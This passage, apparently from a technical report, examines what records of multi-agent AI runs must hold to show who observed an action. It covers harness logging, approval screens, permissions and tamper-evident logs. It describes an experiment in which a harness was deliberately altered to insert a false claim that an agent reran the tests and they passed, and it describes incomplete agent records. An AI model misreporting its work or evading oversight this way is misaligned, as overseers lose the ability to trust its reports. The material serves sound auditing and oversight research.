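OpenAI describes one way to do this, called trimming, in which the harness keeps the last turns of the conversation, up to a fixed number, and drops the older ones. The recent turns stay word for word, but earlier constraints, identifiers and decisions can disappear abruptly. Suppose the harness keeps ten turns, and in turn 2 the supervisor writes that no address may go out unless the names match. In turn 12, the context begins with turn 3, so the agent can no longer see the instruction. The log still shows that the agent received it in turn 2, which could mislead a reader into thinking the agent could see it in turn 12.

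The other common method is to replace older messages with a summary. A summary can carry an early instruction through a long run, but the model that writes it may leave the instruction out or change its meaning. OpenAI calls the gradual distortion of facts through such rewriting "summary drift".

Trimming follows a fixed rule, so an auditor who has the complete log and knows the number of turns kept can work out what the context held at each step. If the context was summarized instead, the auditor cannot establish what the agent still had unless the harness stored the summary, because the model could have written it differently.

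Claude Code records when it summarises a sub-agent's context, which Anthropic calls compaction. In Anthropic's example entry, compaction started automatically and the context held 167,189 tokens beforehand, but the entry has no field for what the summary omitted. Compacting the main conversation does not affect the sub-agents' transcripts, so the orchestrator may lose a sub-agent's report from its context while the sub-agent's full transcript remains on disk.

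A software update can also change what agents receive. In handoffs, OpenAI's Agents SDK used to give the next agent the separate messages of the user and the earlier agent by default. Version 0.6.0 changed the default to packing the history into a single message, which OpenAI describes as a "concise, predictable recap". Version 0.7.0 made this form optional and switched it off by default. If an operator installed both updates and changed nothing else, agents that took over conversations between the two updates would have received the history in a different form from those before and after. To reconstruct who saw what, an auditor needs the operator's code and the version of the harness that was running at the time.

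### Exposure that nobody intended

The same infrastructure can show an action to parties not meant to see it. According to Pirch and colleagues, the message list typically includes tool results and intermediate reasoning along with the text meant for the user. How much of it the user sees depends on the chat service, the software that connects the agent to it, and a setting for the level of detail. Users may therefore see sensitive data in intermediate messages that nobody meant to show them. If an engineer at the retailer raised the level of detail to trace a fault and forgot to lower it, customers might receive database results along with their answers.

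Nothing within a context is hidden from the model. Pirch and colleagues tested four OpenClaw-type agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. They compare this to an operating system that fails to keep its programs' memory separate. If the retailer's mail agent answered several customers from a single context, the model would see Mr Hall's order while writing to the others, and whether the order stayed out of their emails would depend only on what the model wrote.

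Agents that share a computer may also learn of one another's work through files, error messages and limits on common resources. For example, Claude Code refuses to start another sub-agent when too many are running, and returns a message that gives this reason. An agent that receives this message learns that others are active. An agent with permission to read the folder where the harness saves transcripts could observe entire runs in which it took no part. To find out which agents could have seen an action, an operator must therefore check what each agent could open, as well as what other agents sent to it.

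Senders can also be wrong about who will receive a message. In Claude Code, a new agent may take a name that an earlier agent used, so a message meant for the earlier agent could go to the new one. According to Anthropic, since version 2.1.199 the harness has checked whether a name still refers to the agent it reached earlier in the conversation, and it blocks the message if not. A sub-agent that can send messages also starts with a list of the other named agents in the session. Agents named later do not appear on this list, so a sub-agent that relies on it may underestimate how many others are working.

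### What people can see

People usually have access to far more information than reaches them. In Claude Code, a panel below the input line lists the running agents, and the user can open any agent's transcript from it. A team's rows disappear 30 seconds after all its agents become idle, so a user who glances at the screen may conclude that the team is gone, although the agents can still receive messages. In the four stages, the panel delivers notice that an agent is working, but the agent's tool calls remain at the access stage until someone opens the transcript.

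Who may open a transcript depends on where it is stored. Claude Code keeps its transcripts as ordinary files on the machine where it runs, so anyone who can read the user's folder can read them. By default, it deletes them after 30 days. An operator that collects transcripts on a central server has to decide which staff may open which logs. Narrow permissions protect customers' data, but they can also hide information from the people with the authority to act on it. If the retailer lets its engineers read transcripts and gives its supervisors only the approval screen, the supervisor who can stop an email cannot see the lookup, and the engineers who can see it do not approve emails.

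An approval prompt shows one action to one person. In Claude Code, prompts from background sub-agents appear in the user's main session and name the sub-agent. Before version 2.1.186, the harness refused any background action that needed a prompt, and the user never saw the request. A prompt interrupts the agent before it acts, but it covers only one tool call, so a supervisor who sees "mail agent wants to send this email" can't tell how the address got into the email unless the harness adds that information.

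Many actions produce no permission prompt. Anthropic recommends approving common operations in advance to reduce interruptions. Teammates also start with most of the lead's permission settings, so if the user has told the lead to skip permission checks, every teammate skips them too. The user then won't see actions that a prompt would have shown them, unless they read the transcripts.

A log can record an approval for a plan that nobody reviewed. In Claude Code, a teammate that has to plan before it acts sends its finished plan to the lead for approval. Claude Code grants the approval in the lead's session as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing the plan. An auditor who finds this entry might wrongly conclude that the lead reviewed it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission checks. Claude Code also does not accept one agent's claim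 that the user has approved something. Only the user or the permission system can give that approval.

### What the model provider and outside services can see

The harness sends the model provider the current context with every call, so a single call late in a run can contain all the earlier tool calls and results that the harness has not trimmed or summarised. Information stored on the operator's machines does not reach the provider unless an agent reads it. For example, Anthropic says that Claude Code never uploads the file containing a team's task list.

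The contract determines what the provider can still read a week later. Under standard terms, providers generally keep the inputs and outputs of calls for a limited period, partly to investigate misuse. Under zero-retention terms, the provider processes the text to produce a reply but does not store it, unless the contract makes an exception. Mr Hall's address reached the provider's servers in both cases. Zero retention protects his privacy, but it means the retailer's auditor cannot get an independent copy of the calls from the provider to compare with the retailer's own log. It also fits poorly with hosted agents, because a service that resumes sessions from a log has to store that log.

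Outside services see the least, and they see even less when agents share an account. Surapani and colleagues explain that the user who requested a task, the agent that chose an action, the software that holds the password and the service that receives the request may all be different entities. The service deals directly only with the software that holds the password. If all of the retailer's agents use one account with the delivery company, the company's log shows that the retailer sent an email at 10:02. The log would be the same if the records agent or an engineer testing the account by hand had sent it. The retailer's own database has the same limitation if every agent logs in under one name.

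An operator can reduce this problem by giving each agent its own credentials. The delivery company's log would then at least identify the mail agent, but it still would not show which customer's request or which supervisor's approval led to the email. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated and remain open to challenge afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably meet all three conditions from end to end. Passing a customer's identity along with every call would help make actions traceable to a person, but it would also give each outside service more personal data.

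Surapani and colleagues also separate the path of authority from the path of information. The path of authority records who allowed whom to act, and runs from the user through the operator and the orchestrator to the sub-agents and tools. The path of information records where a piece of text came from and where it could go. In the retailer's case, the supervisor's approval is part of the path of authority for the email, while Mr Hall's address travelled from the database through the records agent, the shared file and the mail agent. An auditor has to follow the path of information to find out who observed the lookup. The supervisor joins that path only at the end, when the address appears on the approval screen.

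### The retailer's parties and actions

The table below applies this to the original case, in which the orchestrator delegates to two sub-agents that share a file. It assumes that the agents use one account for outside services, that a monitor receives the text of all outgoing emails, that the supervisor sees only the approval screen, and that the mail agent ends with the message "reply sent". The classes describe what had reached each party by the time the email arrived, whether or not anyone paid attention to it. "Access only" means that the party could have looked but had received nothing.

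| Party | Lookup of Mr Hall's order | Report that the order is in the file | Approval of the email | Sending of the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Full | Full | Oblivious | Oblivious |
| Orchestrator | Partial, through the report | Full | Oblivious | Partial, through "reply sent" |
| Mail agent | Has the result from the file, but not the query | Oblivious | Oblivious, unless the harness adds the approval to its context | Full |
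| Email monitor | Oblivious | Oblivious | Oblivious | Full |
| Supervisor | Oblivious | Oblivious | Full | Full, as far as the screen shows the email |
| Engineers | Access only, through the transcripts | Access only | Access only, if the harness logs approvals | Access only |
| Model provider | Its servers received the query and the order | Its servers received the report | Oblivious, unless the approval enters a context | Its servers received the text of the email |
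| Delivery company | Oblivious | Oblivious | Oblivious | Full, but it sees only the retailer's shared account as the sender |
| Ms Price | Oblivious | Oblivious | Oblivious | Full, once the email arrives |
| Mr Hall | Oblivious | Oblivious | Oblivious | Oblivious |

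## What must a record contain to show who observed an action?

Someone who knows the retailer's settings can work out who could see each action, but an auditor who arrives a month later has only the record. Most records of agent runs are about who acted, not who could see the action.

### What an ordinary trace holds

The usual record of a run is a trace, a list of steps in which each entry gives the actor, the tool, the arguments, the output, the time and the parent step (the earlier step that led to this one). For the retailer's lookup, an entry might look like this:

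```
actor:      records_agent
tool:       get_order
arguments:  order number, one digit wrong
output:     Mr Hall's order, with his address
time:       09:57:10
parent:     instruction from the orchestrator
```

This entry is good evidence of who acted, because it identifies the agent, preserves the wrong digit and can be traced back to the orchestrator's instruction. It is much weaker evidence of who saw the lookup. The records agent probably received the output, since it made the call, but no field shows whether anyone else saw it, so the entry would be the same if three engineers had been reading along.

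The trace also doesn't show how information travelled between steps. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the connections. The entry for the email includes Mr Hall's address in its arguments, but doesn't show that the address came from the shared file.

### Fields for the observers

The record needs an entry for each time information reaches a party. A delivery event records that the harness put a text into an agent's context or on a person's screen. A read event records that a party opened something itself, such as a file or a transcript. Both entries need to include the recipient, the time and the exact version of the text, because a shared file may change later. Agents' reads often appear in the trace already, since an agent opens a file with a tool call. An engineer who opens a transcript in a text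 editor leaves no entry in the trace, so the operator has to log access to transcripts separately.

Read events can be useful during a run. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, includes a log that flags any single request that reads private data from two offices, but does not block it. A similar check at the retailer could have flagged that a question from Ms Price led an agent to open another customer's order.

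The record must also contain the context sent with each call to the model, or enough information to rebuild it, because the harness may later drop or summarise a delivered text. Complete contexts can also show that an agent did not receive something. If Mr Hall's order appears in none of the orchestrator's contexts before 10:02, the orchestrator had not received it by then.

Storing every context also means storing Mr Hall's address many times, and everyone who may read the log becomes another possible observer of the address. One compromise is to store a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Each log entry in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* contains the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the arguments. An auditor cannot read the arguments from the hash, but can use it to check whether a copy of them is the right one. This protects customers,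 but makes the log much less useful if nobody kept the original.

The next field records the permissions in force at the time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for securing agents on Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines), places a gateway between agents and their tools. For each call, the gateway sends the agent, user, tool, arguments and session details to a program that applies the operator's rules. The gateway then logs the call with the decision and an identifier that links it to related entries. The program needs the arguments because the tool's name may not show whether a call is dangerous. For example, changing the number of running copies of a service is usually routine, but setting it to zero stops the service.

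Such an entry shows what the acting agent was allowed to do. To find possible observers, an auditor also needs to know who else could have opened the order while it was in the shared file. The log has to record who had access at the time, because current permissions would omit an engineer who has since lost access.

The record of an approval needs to include what the approver saw on screen. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that intercepts agents' tool calls and can hold a risky one until a person decides. The reviewer sees the tool's name, its full arguments and the signs of risk that the program found, then selects "Allow" or "Block". On such a screen, the retailer's supervisor would see the whole email but not the lookup. An auditor could not tell from an entry containing only "approved" and a user name whether the supervisor's screen had shown the whole email, its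 first two lines, or the email next to the order it was based on.

### Proof of sending and proof of receipt

The last field is an acknowledgement from the recipient. Security engineers use the term non-repudiation for evidence that prevents a party from credibly denying what it did. Evidence of origin ties a message to its sender, and evidence of receipt ties it to its recipient. A sender can produce evidence of origin without anyone else's help by signing the message. Evidence of receipt has to come from the recipient, or from someone who can see the message arrive, because the sender's log looks the same if the message gets lost on the way.

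Recipients may have reasons not to acknowledge a message. Suppose the retailer's orchestrator warns a courier's agent that an address is wrong. If the retailer sends the warning first, the courier can read it, ignore it and never return a receipt. If the courier has to sign the receipt first, the retailer could then send a different message or none. A common solution is for the retailer to deposit the warning with a third party that both sides trust. Once the courier signs for it, the third party releases the warning to the courier and the receipt to the retailer.

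Within one operator's system, the harness can serve as the third party. It puts the text into the recipient's context, so it can log the delivery without the recipient's cooperation. It should log the text as the recipient got it, including any changes the harness made. This evidence is only as reliable as the harness, which the operator controls.

An automatic receipt proves only that a message was delivered. An agent's statement "I have read the order" adds little, because a model can write that whether or not the order affected anything else it wrote. A reply that repeats a detail found only in the message is much better evidence. If the harness had required the mail agent to state the name on the order before writing to Ms Price, the answer "Mr Hall" would have been such a reply, and the harness could have compared the two names and stopped the email. A model's reply to a call is a weaker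 receipt of this kind, since it shows that the request reached the provider's servers.

### Five dimensions of an auditable record

Nian and colleagues ask what any record must contain before an auditor can defend a verdict. Each of their five dimensions corresponds to one question and has two metrics:

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action Coverage Rate: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all. Record Fidelity: for those that do, the average share of necessary fields that the record preserves |
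| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle Phase Coverage: the share of phases, such as a retry or an approval, that the record identifies. Gap Burden: the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
| Policy checkability | Can an auditor decide whether the action complied? | Structural Policy Decidability Rate: the share of rules that the record can settle. Audit Detection Latency: the time from a violation until the record is sufficient to establish it |
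| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution Completeness: the share of relevant actions with a complete chain of responsibility. Attribution Chain Depth: the average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Integrity Strength: four levels, from no protection to digital signatures. Verification Cost: the time needed to check the whole record |

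The two metrics in the same row can differ widely. A log that records only the name of each tool called has an Action Coverage Rate of 1 but a Record Fidelity close to 0. A high average can also hide the gap that matters most. Suppose the retailer's record covers the lookup, the report, the approval and the email, and each needs four fields. If the lookup entry lacks two fields, the order number and the order returned, and the other entries are complete, Record Fidelity is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.875. The score is high even though the record lacks the fields needed to show whose order the agent opened.

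A run counts as auditable if it meets the thresholds that the operator sets, for its own deployment, on seven of the ten metrics. The other three, the two measures of time and the chain depth, describe how quickly and how well an audit works. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no empirical guidance on where to set the thresholds, so two operators could reach different verdicts on the same record.

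Gaps in lifecycle coverage are ambiguous. If a record contains no approval phase, either the approval never happened or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may be necessary to distinguish these cases, and they regard the problem as open. The same problem arises when identifying observers, because a missing read event shows that an engineer did not read something only if the system would have logged the read.

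None of the ten metrics counts observers. But if an operator adopts a rule about observation, the fields needed to check that rule become necessary fields in the framework.

### When a record cannot decide a rule

Nian and colleagues limit policy checkability to rules that a program can check from the record, such as "this tool requires prior approval by the user". The check can return comply, violate or undecidable (⊥). Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which the result must be undecidable.

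Let π be a rule, *F*(π) the set of fields that the rule requires, and *S*(π) the steps whose entries could help decide it. *S*(π) must contain at least one step. For the record *L*, the proposition is:

If some field *f* in *F*(π) is missing from what *L* preserves about every step in *S*(π), then π(*L*) = ⊥.

The proof is short:

1. By definition, a record can decide a rule only if the relevant steps, taken together, supply every field that the rule requires.
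2. If *f* is missing from each of those steps, it is also missing from all of them taken together.
3. The record therefore does not supply every required field, and the rule is undecidable.

Nian and colleagues say this is not a deep result. It matters in practice because adding entries does not help if they all lack the same field.

Suppose a rule requires that a person see an email's text before it is sent. To check compliance, an auditor needs the text that was sent and when it was sent, as well as the text shown on screen, who it was shown to and when. An ordinary trace records the email and its time in the entry for sending, and the supervisor's account and the time of the decision in the entry for approval. If neither entry includes the displayed text, the auditor cannot tell whether the rule was followed, even though the log contains the word "approved". The mail agent might have changed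 the email after the supervisor saw it, or the screen might have cut off the last paragraph, which contained the address.

With the displayed text in the record, the auditor can compare it with the email that was sent. If the two match and the display came first, the record shows that the text was delivered to the supervisor, and the retailer complied with the rule in that sense of "seen". If "seen" means that the supervisor noticed the address, even the best log cannot settle whether the retailer complied, because a harness cannot record what a person noticed. An operator who wants a checkable rule should write "the complete text must have been displayed to a person before it was sent".

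The proposition requires more evidence than a careful auditor would. Suppose the displayed text is missing, but the log shows that the email was sent at 10:02 and the approval screen first opened at 10:05. If nobody could have seen the email anywhere else, the times alone prove a violation. The formal result is still "undecidable", because the definition allows neither verdict unless every required field is present.

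The proposition also does not catch every gap. Suppose the harness stored the displayed text for the first version of the email but not for the second. The proposition no longer applies, because the field is present somewhere among the relevant steps, but the auditor still cannot tell what the supervisor saw of the version that was sent. An operator should therefore check that each approval has its own copy of the displayed text.

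If information is missing from the record and left no trace elsewhere, later analysis cannot recover it. The operator therefore has to decide before the run which questions people should be able to answer from the record.

### Recording an action before it happens

Nian and colleagues use a test of the program described in *AEGIS* to argue that keeping a record with all these fields is practical. The program intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it and writes an entry that includes the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. If the program holds a call for review, the agent stays paused while the program checks every two seconds for a person's decision, for up to five minutes.

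Yuan and colleagues report that the program supports 14 agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build harnesses. In their tests, the program blocked all 48 attacks, which they had selected from known techniques such as smuggling destructive commands into a database query. On 500 harmless calls it raised 6 false alarms (1.2%), all for legitimate database queries that contained an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the checks added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this, since a call to a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds.

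The delay is the most relevant of these results because it suggests that an operator can write a detailed entry for every tool call without slowing its agents much. The 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls tested whether the program made the right decision, not whether an auditor could reconstruct events from its log. Yuan and colleagues don't break down the results by framework, so "14" is the number of frameworks the software can connect to. The testers also have a stake in the result, since two of them co-wrote *Auditable Agents*, where Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence relies on their own tools and call for independent replication.

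The program is better at recording which agent made a call than at recording the chain of delegation behind it. It sits between the agent and the tool, so it can identify the immediate executor and the session. But the orchestrator delegates the task earlier, in another context. At the retailer, the entry for the email would name the mail agent but might not connect it to the orchestrator or to Ms Price's question. Nian and colleagues list capturing the full chain as an open problem, because different frameworks describe events in different formats.

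A logging program that sits between agents and tools can also miss observers. It would log the mail agent opening the shared file, since that is a tool call. It would not log calls that bypass it, or a report that the harness copies from one agent's context into another's without a tool call. To know who received what, an operator must also record deliveries in the harness.

### Sorting the retailer's parties

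The following illustrative log assumes that the harness logs every action by an agent and every text it delivers. The harness also stores the permissions on each file and transcript, but does not log when staff open them. The email contains Mr Hall's address but not his name.

| Entry | Time | Action | Text delivered, and to whom | Who else may open it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:57:02 | Orchestrator delegates the lookup | Ms Price's question, to the records agent | Engineers |
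| 2 | 09:57:10 | Records agent queries the database with a wrong digit | Mr Hall's order, to the records agent | Engineers |
| 3 | 09:57:15 | Records agent saves the order in the shared file | "Saved", to the records agent | Orchestrator, mail agent and engineers (the file) |
| 4 | 09:57:21 | Records agent reports | "Order found" and the file's location, to the orchestrator | Engineers |
| 5 | 09:57:30 | Orchestrator delegates the reply | Ms Price's question and the file's location, to the mail agent | Engineers |
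| 6 | 09:57:38 | Mail agent opens the shared file | Mr Hall's order, to the mail agent | Engineers |
| 7 | 09:58:04 | Mail agent asks to send the email | The email, to the monitor | Engineers |
| 8 | 09:59:40 | Harness opens the approval screen | The email, to the supervisor | Engineers |
| 9 | 10:01:52 | Supervisor approves the email | "Approved", to the mail agent | Engineers |
| 10 | 10:02:00 | Harness sends the email | The email, to the delivery company, which confirms receipt | Engineers |

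An auditor wants to know who, before the email was sent, had received the information that the order was Mr Hall's. The parties fall into three groups.

A party is a proven observer of an action if the log records that the action was delivered to or read by that party. The records agent received the order in entry 2, and the mail agent received it in entry 6. The model provider's servers must also have received it, because both agents acted on replies from their models. The retailer's log does not show whether any employee of the provider read the stored calls.

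Possible observers had permission to see the information and a way to reach it, but the log does not show whether they looked at it. The engineers could have opened the file or the transcripts at any time after 09:57:15 without the system logging it.

A party is excluded if it had no way to reach the information, or if a complete record of what it received does not contain it. The orchestrator is excluded, even though it knew where the file was, because the log has every text delivered to it and the order is not among them. It is a proven observer of a different fact, that a lookup took place. The monitor, the supervisor and the delivery company received only the email, and none of them could open the file. Ms Price had received nothing yet. These exclusions assume that nobody passed the name on by telephone or recognised the address.

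If entry 8 did not include the text that the approval screen displayed, the log would still show that the screen opened and that the supervisor approved the email two minutes later. It would not show whether the screen displayed the order next to the email, with Mr Hall's name at the top.

| Group | Full log | Without the displayed text |
|---|---|---|
| Proven observers | Records agent, mail agent, model provider's servers | Records agent, mail agent, model provider's servers |
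| Possible observers | Engineers | Engineers, **supervisor** |
| Excluded parties | Orchestrator, monitor, **supervisor**, delivery company, Ms Price | Orchestrator, monitor, delivery company, Ms Price |

Removing the field for the displayed text changes what the log can show about only one party, the supervisor, who had the authority to stop the email. With the full log, the supervisor can show that the name was never on the screen. Without that field, neither the supervisor nor the retailer can show whether it was. It is also impossible to check the rule that a person must have seen the text before it was sent, since no other entry contains the displayed text.

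Deleting the last column instead would make the supervisor a possible observer for another reason, because the auditor could no longer tell who was able to open the file. Any other employee with an account would also become a possible observer. But if the retailer added a log of every time someone opened a file or transcript, the auditor could either prove that a given engineer was an observer or rule that engineer out.

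The calculation is easy because one harness wrote all ten entries using one clock. If the delivery company and the database kept their own logs, the auditor would have to use Lamport's happened-before relation to order the events by the messages sent between systems instead of by timestamp.

### From proposal to standard

Much of the recent work on agent records follows a 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues. They wanted governments and others to know who uses AI agents, and where, why and how. They assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out. They presented these as options that needed more research, and did not call for immediate adoption.

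An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Chan and colleagues describe three design decisions: which outputs carry the identifier, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that an agent is involved. When an agent sends a request to an outside service, the identifier could be an extra line of data sent with it. The delivery company could then log that the retailer's mail agent had sent the email, even if all of the retailer's agents shared an account. The identifier can also come with an "agent card" that lists, for example, the agent's tools and permissions, its user, and whether a person or another agent started it. This would help an auditor follow the chain of delegation.

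Activity logs record selected inputs and outputs of an agent. Chan and colleagues propose that both the deployer and the providers of outside tools keep them, with more detail where the risk is higher. The logs could range from brief summaries to a record of everything the agent does. Chan and colleagues also want to limit who can read the logs and to show each reader only what that reader needs. The logs are mainly meant for tracing harm back to its source after an incident. The logged inputs also provide a partial record of observation, since they show what reached the agent.

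Since then, developers have started to agree on common names for such fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets conventions for monitoring data so that one company's software can read another's traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines what to record when a program creates or calls an agent. Each span, the record of one operation with its start and end, must name the operation and the model provider. It should also include the agent's identifier, name and version and the conversation's identifier, where these exist. The identifiers that Chan and colleagues had in mind now have a standard place in a trace, at least inside the operator's own system.

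The conventions have changed often. They once treated every message as a separate event, but according to Greptime (2026), which sells a database for monitoring data, this produced too many events in long conversations and made them hard to search. Version 1.37 changed how traces record the chat history. Later versions added details of tool calls, conventions for the Model Context Protocol and a span for retrieving data. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions for generative AI to their own repository in June 2026. The conventions still had "Development" status, and the new repository had no official release by 21 August 2026. An auditor who compares traces from different months may therefore find the same information under different names.

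The conventions include a field, "gen_ai.input.messages", for the chat history that an agent's model received as input, which is close to the context an auditor needs. But OpenTelemetry classes this field as "Opt-In", along with the agent's standing instructions, so software that follows the conventions leaves both out unless somebody switches them on. Operators have good reasons to leave them off, since the messages contain customers' data and take up a lot of space. If the retailer left them off, its trace could follow the conventions fully but lack the messages that the mail agent's model received after the agent opened Mr Hall's order.

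## Can an outsider check a log that the system wrote about itself?

Even with every field switched on, a trace is the retailer's own account of what its agents did, because the retailer's harness wrote it. A faulty harness could omit an entry, and an employee who wanted to protect the company could change one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks whether someone who was not there can check such a record without trusting its writer. It calls a record hearsay if the only evidence for it comes from the harness. The term refers to the courtroom rule that what a party says about its own conduct does not prove it.

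### Four ways to protect a log

A log is tamper-evident if a reader can detect later changes to it. The usual methods all start with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, compute the hash of entry *k* like this:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

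H is the hash function, ‖ joins the parts, and s, t and c are the entry's sequence number, type and content. If somebody at the retailer corrects the wrong digit in entry 2 of the ten-entry log, the hashes of entries 2 to 10 all change. An auditor who received the hash of entry 10 on the day can recompute the chain and find that it no longer matches. But if nobody outside the retailer has a hash from before the change, the retailer can change entry 2, recompute the hashes from there on and hand over a chain with no visible break.

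A hash chain is weakest at its end. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 synthetic events. The chain alone exposed the changes at nine of them but missed those to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash.

A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that the holder of the matching secret key signed exactly this text. If the retailer signs the hash of entry 10 and sends it to the auditor, it commits itself to all ten entries, since that hash depends on all of them. If the retailer later produces a different version of those entries, the auditor can use the signature as evidence against the retailer, assuming nobody has stolen the secret key.

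A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without reading the others. The program hashes every entry in a batch, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. For four entries with the hashes a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)). To prove that the third entry belongs to the batch, the retailer gives the auditor that entry, d and H(a ‖ b), and the auditor recomputes the root. In a batch of 1,024 entries, the proof needs ten hashes. The retailer could show a regulator the supervisor's approval without revealing Mr Hall's order.

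An outside timestamp shows that a log existed by a certain time. The retailer sends its latest hash to a timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. The retailer can also publish the hash on a public blockchain, which is useful if the parties to a dispute never agreed on a service they both trust. Either way, the retailer can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last timestamp. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that this window lasts 100 seconds if an agent produces one event per second and the operator publishes a hash after every 100 events.

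| Method | What an outsider can check | What the log keeper can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | The log matches a hash that the outsider already has | Rewrite the whole chain if no outsider has a hash |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key committed to this text | Sign a false text |
| Merkle tree | An entry belongs to a batch whose root the outsider has | Leave an entry out of the batch |
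| Outside timestamp | The log existed in this form by a certain time | Change or invent entries before the timestamp |

### False entries with valid hashes

All four methods protect a text from the moment somebody hashes, signs or timestamps it. None of them compares the text with what happened.

Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, an open-source programming agent. They modified its harness to protect its own record with a hash chain, then made it falsify that record during the run. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a passage the model had never written, in which the agent claimed to have rerun the tests and found that they all passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it over the false record. A signature by the harness would also have been valid, and an outside timestamp would only have proved that the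 false record existed by a certain time.

The same would happen at the retailer if the harness logged that the approval screen displayed the whole email when the screen had cut off the address. In the five dimensions of Nian and colleagues, the highest level of evidence integrity is a digitally signed record. This log could reach that level and still contain the wrong entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the same limit when an attacker takes over the computer an agent runs on. Their system can protect entries written before the break-in, but it cannot guarantee that later entries are true.

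### Different logs for different readers

A log keeper can also keep two versions of a log, each with a valid hash chain. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a server with only 10 units of storage grants 8 to one client and 5 to another. It shows each client a log that contains only that client's request. Each log looks correct, so neither client can discover the problem alone. The retailer could likewise give a regulator a log showing that the supervisor saw the whole email, and give Mr Hall's lawyer one showing that the supervisor did not.

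If a log keeper forks its log and shows two readers different branches, they can discover this by comparing the signed hashes they received. No single chain can contain both hashes, so the log keeper's signatures on both prove that it kept two logs. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated ten such forks. Their hash chain and Merkle tree detected none of them, because each branch was internally consistent. They detected all ten by comparing the branches with hashes published on a blockchain.

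*PeerReview* makes such comparisons routine, and it is the usual source for the idea that each party keeps its own signed log. In this system, every computer in a network has a set of witnesses, which are other computers that check its log. When one computer sends a message to another, the following happens:

1. The sender enters the message in its log and sends it with a signed hash of the entry.
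2. The receiver checks the signature and enters the message in its own log, together with the sender's signed hash. It can't invent a message, because it would lack the sender's signature.
3. The receiver returns an acknowledgement with a signed hash of its entry. The sender now has proof that the receiver logged the message.
4. Each of them forwards the other's signed hash to the other's witnesses.
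5. From time to time, a witness asks for all entries between the earliest and the latest hash it has received, and checks that every hash in between lies on the same chain.
6. The witness feeds the logged inputs into a reference copy of the software and compares its outputs with the logged ones.

A computer is "exposed" if there is proof against it, and "suspected" as long as it fails to answer a challenge or acknowledge a message. The system guarantees completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct one, every correct computer will eventually expose or permanently suspect either the culprit or an accomplice that passed on the effects. It also means that a computer that never acknowledges a correct computer's message will eventually be permanently suspected. Accuracy means that correct computers never expose or permanently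 suspect each other.

Completeness requires at least one correct member in each group of a computer and its witnesses. If the system must catch every violation, the number of messages also grows with the square of the number of computers, which limits the system to some hundreds of computers. It can grow much larger if its users accept a small chance of missing a violation.

These guarantees do not cover false information from outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log may still be consistent, so a witness would need a second station or a satellite image to find the error.

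The replay in step 6 is a further problem for AI agents because it requires software that always produces the same output from the same input, and a hosted language model may answer the same context differently each time. A witness could treat the model's replies as inputs and replay only the harness, but then the replay would not show whether the replies were genuine.

Separate logs would add little within the retailer's own system, because the records agent, the mail agent and the orchestrator all run in one harness, which would write all three logs and hold all three keys. The method fits better between organisations. If the retailer, the courier and the delivery company each kept a signed log and acknowledged one another's messages, none of them could later deny logging a message it had acknowledged.

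### What agent frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands. They found no record that an outsider can check without trusting the runtime, the software that carries out the run. Three frameworks keep a log to which the runtime only adds entries, and in one of them the runtime also computes a checksum over the log, but an outsider would still have to trust the runtime in all three. The other thirteen keep no such log. The sample did not include Claude Code because its source code is not public.

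A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A model from another company repeated the work and also found no such record. It agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. Human annotators re-judged some of the audit's other properties but not this one, so the finding rests on two models' judgements and on citations that others can check.

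The same researchers found that records can be incomplete even when nobody interferes with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for programming tasks, accepts only one tool call per turn. If a reply contains more than one, the harness rejects the whole reply and prompts the model to try again with one call. The saved record omits both the rejected reply and the harness's message about it. The harness treats a call with unacceptable arguments the same way. In 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made.

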